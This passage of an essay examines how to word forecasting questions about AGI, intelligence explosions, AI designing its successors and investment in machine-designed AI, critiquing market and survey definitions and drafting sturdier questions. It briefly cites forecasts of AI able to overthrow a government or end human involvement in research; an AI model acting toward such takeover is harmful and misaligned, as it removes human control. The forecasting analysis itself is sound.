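- score at least 75 per cent in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90 per cent on average
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

These tests are far more definite than "AGI", but they leave room for argument. The system must pass the Turing test "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough, and a system could pass once by luck. The system must also be "unified", which means, for example, that it can describe its own reasoning on the knowledge test. A language model that calls on a separate program to control the robot could describe everything that program did, but judges might disagree about whether the two make up one system.

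The question resolves on whichever comes first: a demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses. A confident company could therefore settle it with a statement years before anyone outside the company saw the car assembled.

Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question will not deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator will decide this by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI. The Metaculus criteria may also be too strict for dating an intelligence explosion, since an AI that does all of a laboratory's research might be unable to assemble a model car, as the criteria require.

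Leaving the decision to experts doesn't remove the problem. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on the agreement of unnamed "industry experts". One trader declined to bet on those terms, saying that such experts are biased.

### Questions about AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, June 2025) announced a Metaculus tournament that breaks the scenario into milestones, including AI capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight. These milestones let forecasters learn something before any explosion occurs. However, a milestone can come true without an explosion, so the scenario's later predictions would not be confirmed even if its early ones were accurate.

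AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines one of the scenario's milestones, the "superhuman coder", partly by whether a company could use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research staff. A company with 500 such staff would need 15,000 agents. If it hired 500 more, it would need 30,000 and might fall back below the threshold without any change in its AI. A fixed number of agents would be less elegant but more stable. Forecasters using the same definition gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, so those differences at least reflect real disagreement about the future.

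Clarifying a threshold after people have started to bet can change what they bet on. This happened in Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, a market on coding ability by January 2027. In April 2025 its creator clarified that an AI agent would have to replace any human developer in all of their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems. This is much harder than winning coding contests, so anyone who had bet yes with contests in mind was in a worse position. The clarification also exempted work specific to AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion.

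### Definitions in expert surveys

METR's pilot survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines larger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in all. To meet the threshold, it would then have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

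The difficulty is in deciding what counts as "the same performance". METR rejected perplexity because it misses improvements made after pretraining, and chose an imaginary panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. The panel would have to estimate how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed, assuming a team had about three months to adapt them. Nobody can run that experiment at a millionfold scale. Two honest panels could reach different answers from the same test results if one gave most weight to office work and the other to scientific discovery.

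The participants also read the terms differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was above 18 per cent, compared with below 0.5 per cent for the superforecasters. Some of that gap may exist because the two groups had different AI systems in mind. The superforecasters' low figures also deserve some suspicion, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most.

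Interviews let people explain what they mean in more detail. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

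The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same, faster and better each time. Their definition includes a "self-sustaining" stage, in which the process can continue without people. The process can reach that stage even if progress on a fixed set of chips does not accelerate. The paper's list of definitions refers to "exponential" growth, but the interview script uses "explosive" growth. Steady doubling every year is exponential, but hardly anyone would call it explosive.

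The interviews produced these main results:

- Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.
- Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.
- Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.
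- Participants were divided on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response when someone crosses them, but almost all favoured more transparency.

These results are much more useful for the reasons people gave than as a poll. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they warn against reading the results as a consensus. The 20 participants who worried about automated research were judging its danger, not estimating the probability of an explosion. The study also counts any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to frontier models as an AI system for automating research. Today's coding agents arguably qualify, although they fall far short of the full automation in Eth and Davidson's original definition.

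One participant, a forecasting researcher, described the main difficulty of writing thresholds: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. The milestones participants suggested illustrate this. Anyone can check whether an AI has written 10,000 lines of code without an error, but that is a long way from an intelligence explosion. A model whose workings nobody understands at all would be more alarming, but judges could argue indefinitely about whether a model fit that description.

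### Forecasts that answer different questions

Well-known forecasts give dates and percentages for different events, though people often compare them as if they referred to the same one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six events that a forecast might predict, from the first AI with a particular ability, through the end of human involvement in AI research, to the death of everyone on Earth.

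In November 2026 Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65 per cent chance that minimal AGI, which matches what most people can do, would arrive before 2028. Clark gives a chance of 60 per cent or more that AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives the same event more than 50 per cent.

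Two other forecasts from that month assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Christiano, in conversation with Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

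| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI matches what most people can do | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Clark | AI could build its successor alone | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Erdil | An explosion yields AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same as Erdil's | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
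| Christiano | AI could overthrow the government | November 2027 | 33% |

Only Erdil and Kokotajlo are answering the same question, so theirs is the only direct disagreement in the table. Clark's and Erdil's forecasts could both be right, though Erdil may not accept Clark's figure. If there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its successor by the end of 2028, and a one-in-three chance that this would lead to an explosion as Erdil defines it by the same date, the chance of both is 20 per cent.

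*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar distinction in reply to Lifland and colleagues. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not about the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that beats experts at nearly everything. That step may depend on collecting data in other fields. The two steps need separate questions, so that news about one does not automatically change the forecast for the other.

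A bet on the forecast by Lifland and colleagues should define the condition about a slowdown by stating how long a pause has to last, and at how many companies, before the bet is void. They could reasonably say the forecast no longer applied if companies paused for six months, but a two-week pause would be a poor excuse.

### A question for the capability threshold

This draft covers all seven parts of the procedure:

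> Will an AI system score higher than the average adult on at least 95 of 100 published mental tasks, in a single round of testing, before 1 January 2030? Three named psychologists will decide by majority vote, based on the developer's report, by 1 July 2030.

Suppose a developer trains a system on the 100 published tasks, and it passes 95 but fails the only five that involve learning from experience. The forecast resolves as yes, although the system could not learn an ordinary office job. The "average adult" score may also have come from unpaid volunteers who rushed through the tasks.

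> Before 1 January 2030, will one AI system score higher than the median of 500 paid adults in each of ten named mental abilities and in learning an unfamiliar office job over five working days? The adults must be drawn at random from the US population, and the tasks must be unpublished. The system must have the same tools and time limits as the adults and cost no more to run than they were paid. It must pass again on new tasks at least 90 days later. A named institute, independent of the developer, runs the tests, and three named psychologists settle any disputes by majority vote no later than 1 July 2030. If the institute has not tested a leading system by the deadline, the question is void.

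The last sentence distinguishes machines failing the tests from nobody running them, so a lack of funding for the tests does not count as evidence against AI. The second test may take place after the deadline, provided the institute finishes before the judges rule.

### A question for the self-design threshold

Manifold put the probability of *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* by the end of 2027 at 31 per cent. The question's title refers to a run costing more than $1 million, but its detailed criteria set the threshold at $10 million, so a $5 million run would meet the first and not the second. Under the criteria, the agent also need only choose one important setting, such as the learning rate, so people could design nearly everything else.

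A draft that fixes the amount still has the second weakness:

> Before 1 January 2030, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind report that AI agents designed and trained a model better than themselves, in a single run costing over $10 million, without human approval of each step? The forecasting site's staff will settle the question by 1 February 2030, based on the company's official report.

Suppose employees write the training recipe and all the tests, while AI agents adjust the learning rate and restart the run when it crashes. The new model is better mainly because the company gave it five times as much compute. A company eager for publicity could describe this as AI designing its successor, and the staff of a forecasting site would have little basis for rejecting that description.

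> Before 1 January 2030, will AI systems at any developer carry out a complete project, from the first proposal to the final tests, that produces a frontier model better at AI research than every system that worked on it? People may start the project, supply the chips and stop it for safety reasons, but they must not choose between proposals, change the design or write tests. The new model must use no more training compute than the developer's previous best model, and the AI systems' work must cost no more than human researchers would have charged for an equally good result. An outside auditor with access to the full records compares the models on unpublished research tasks and settles the question by 1 January 2031.

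The limit on training compute ensures that gains from a bigger budget aren't counted as gains from a better design. One project is enough to show that AI can do the work, though a second would guard against luck. The estimate of what human researchers would have charged is the weakest part, because two careful auditors could easily differ by a factor of two. The question should specify how to make this estimate, such as by using the average cost of the developer's last three comparable projects.

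### A question for the investment threshold

> Before 1 January 2030, will outside investors commit at least $100 million to building an AI system that a machine designed? The forecasting site's staff will decide by 1 February 2030, based on a report by a major financial news organisation.

Suppose three famous researchers ask a chatbot for a design and put "designed by AI" on their slides. Investors back them, but would have done so with any design or none. One investor is a chipmaker whose $100 million consists of discounts on its own chips. The forecast would resolve to yes based on accurate news reports, even though no investor preferred a machine's work to a person's.

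A funding threshold could be hard to settle because reports may give different amounts. Clark wrote that Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million, while reports of its launch gave $650 million. Whether the company had passed a $600 million threshold would have depended on which report the judge read and when.

> Before 1 January 2030, will outside investors pay at least $100 million in cash to build a named AI system designed by a machine, after turning down a human team's design for the same purpose and budget? The answer is yes only if no person changed the machine's design and another investor offered to fund the human team's design. Money from companies that sell chips or computing services to the project does not count. Work must continue for six months after the first payment. An auditor who can see both proposals and the payment records will decide the answer by 1 January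 2031.

The other investor's offer matters because a start-up could otherwise commission a weak human design just to reject it. Even this version excludes governments and self-funded companies, so it suits a bet about what investors will do better than a warning about AI.

### Secrecy and gaming

When a question relies on public announcements, its outcome depends on both whether the event happens and whether the company reveals it. On the market about AI-managed training runs, a price of 31 per cent could therefore mean a 31 per cent chance of an event that the company would certainly announce, or a 62 per cent chance of one that it would announce half the time.

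Companies might not disclose that a model has crossed a threshold. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. The most common reason given for secrecy was to preserve a lead over competitors. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 17 of the 25, for a broader statement that also covers advanced coding systems and use by governments.

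Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* excludes questions about secret systems on the grounds that they are impossible to settle accurately. That is sensible for a bet but doesn't help a regulator, who may care most about unannounced systems. A regulator can instead give an auditor confidential access and publish only the verdict and a short account of the method. METR's study inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can do such work, though the public then has to trust conclusions it can't check. If a company refuses access, the answer should be "unknown", and a safety rule can treat the refusal as grounds for further action.

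Companies may also try to meet or avoid a threshold on a technicality. A start-up looking for investors has a reason to claim that its AI designed a successor, while a large developer facing a compulsory pause has a reason to deny it. The large developer could avoid the $10 million rule for a single run by splitting a $16 million project into two runs of $8 million. Counting the combined cost of all runs that contribute to one model would prevent this. Keeping the test tasks unpublished makes it harder to train for them, and spot checks can show whether a person has been quietly approving the agents' choices.

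No list of precautions will cover every trick, so a writer can add a clause that lets the judge reject a result that meets the wording but plainly defeats the stated purpose. The clause makes the outcome less predictable, which is a serious drawback in a bet but probably worth accepting in a safety rule. In either case, the judge should have no financial stake in the answer, and any change to the wording should apply only to people who sign up after the change.
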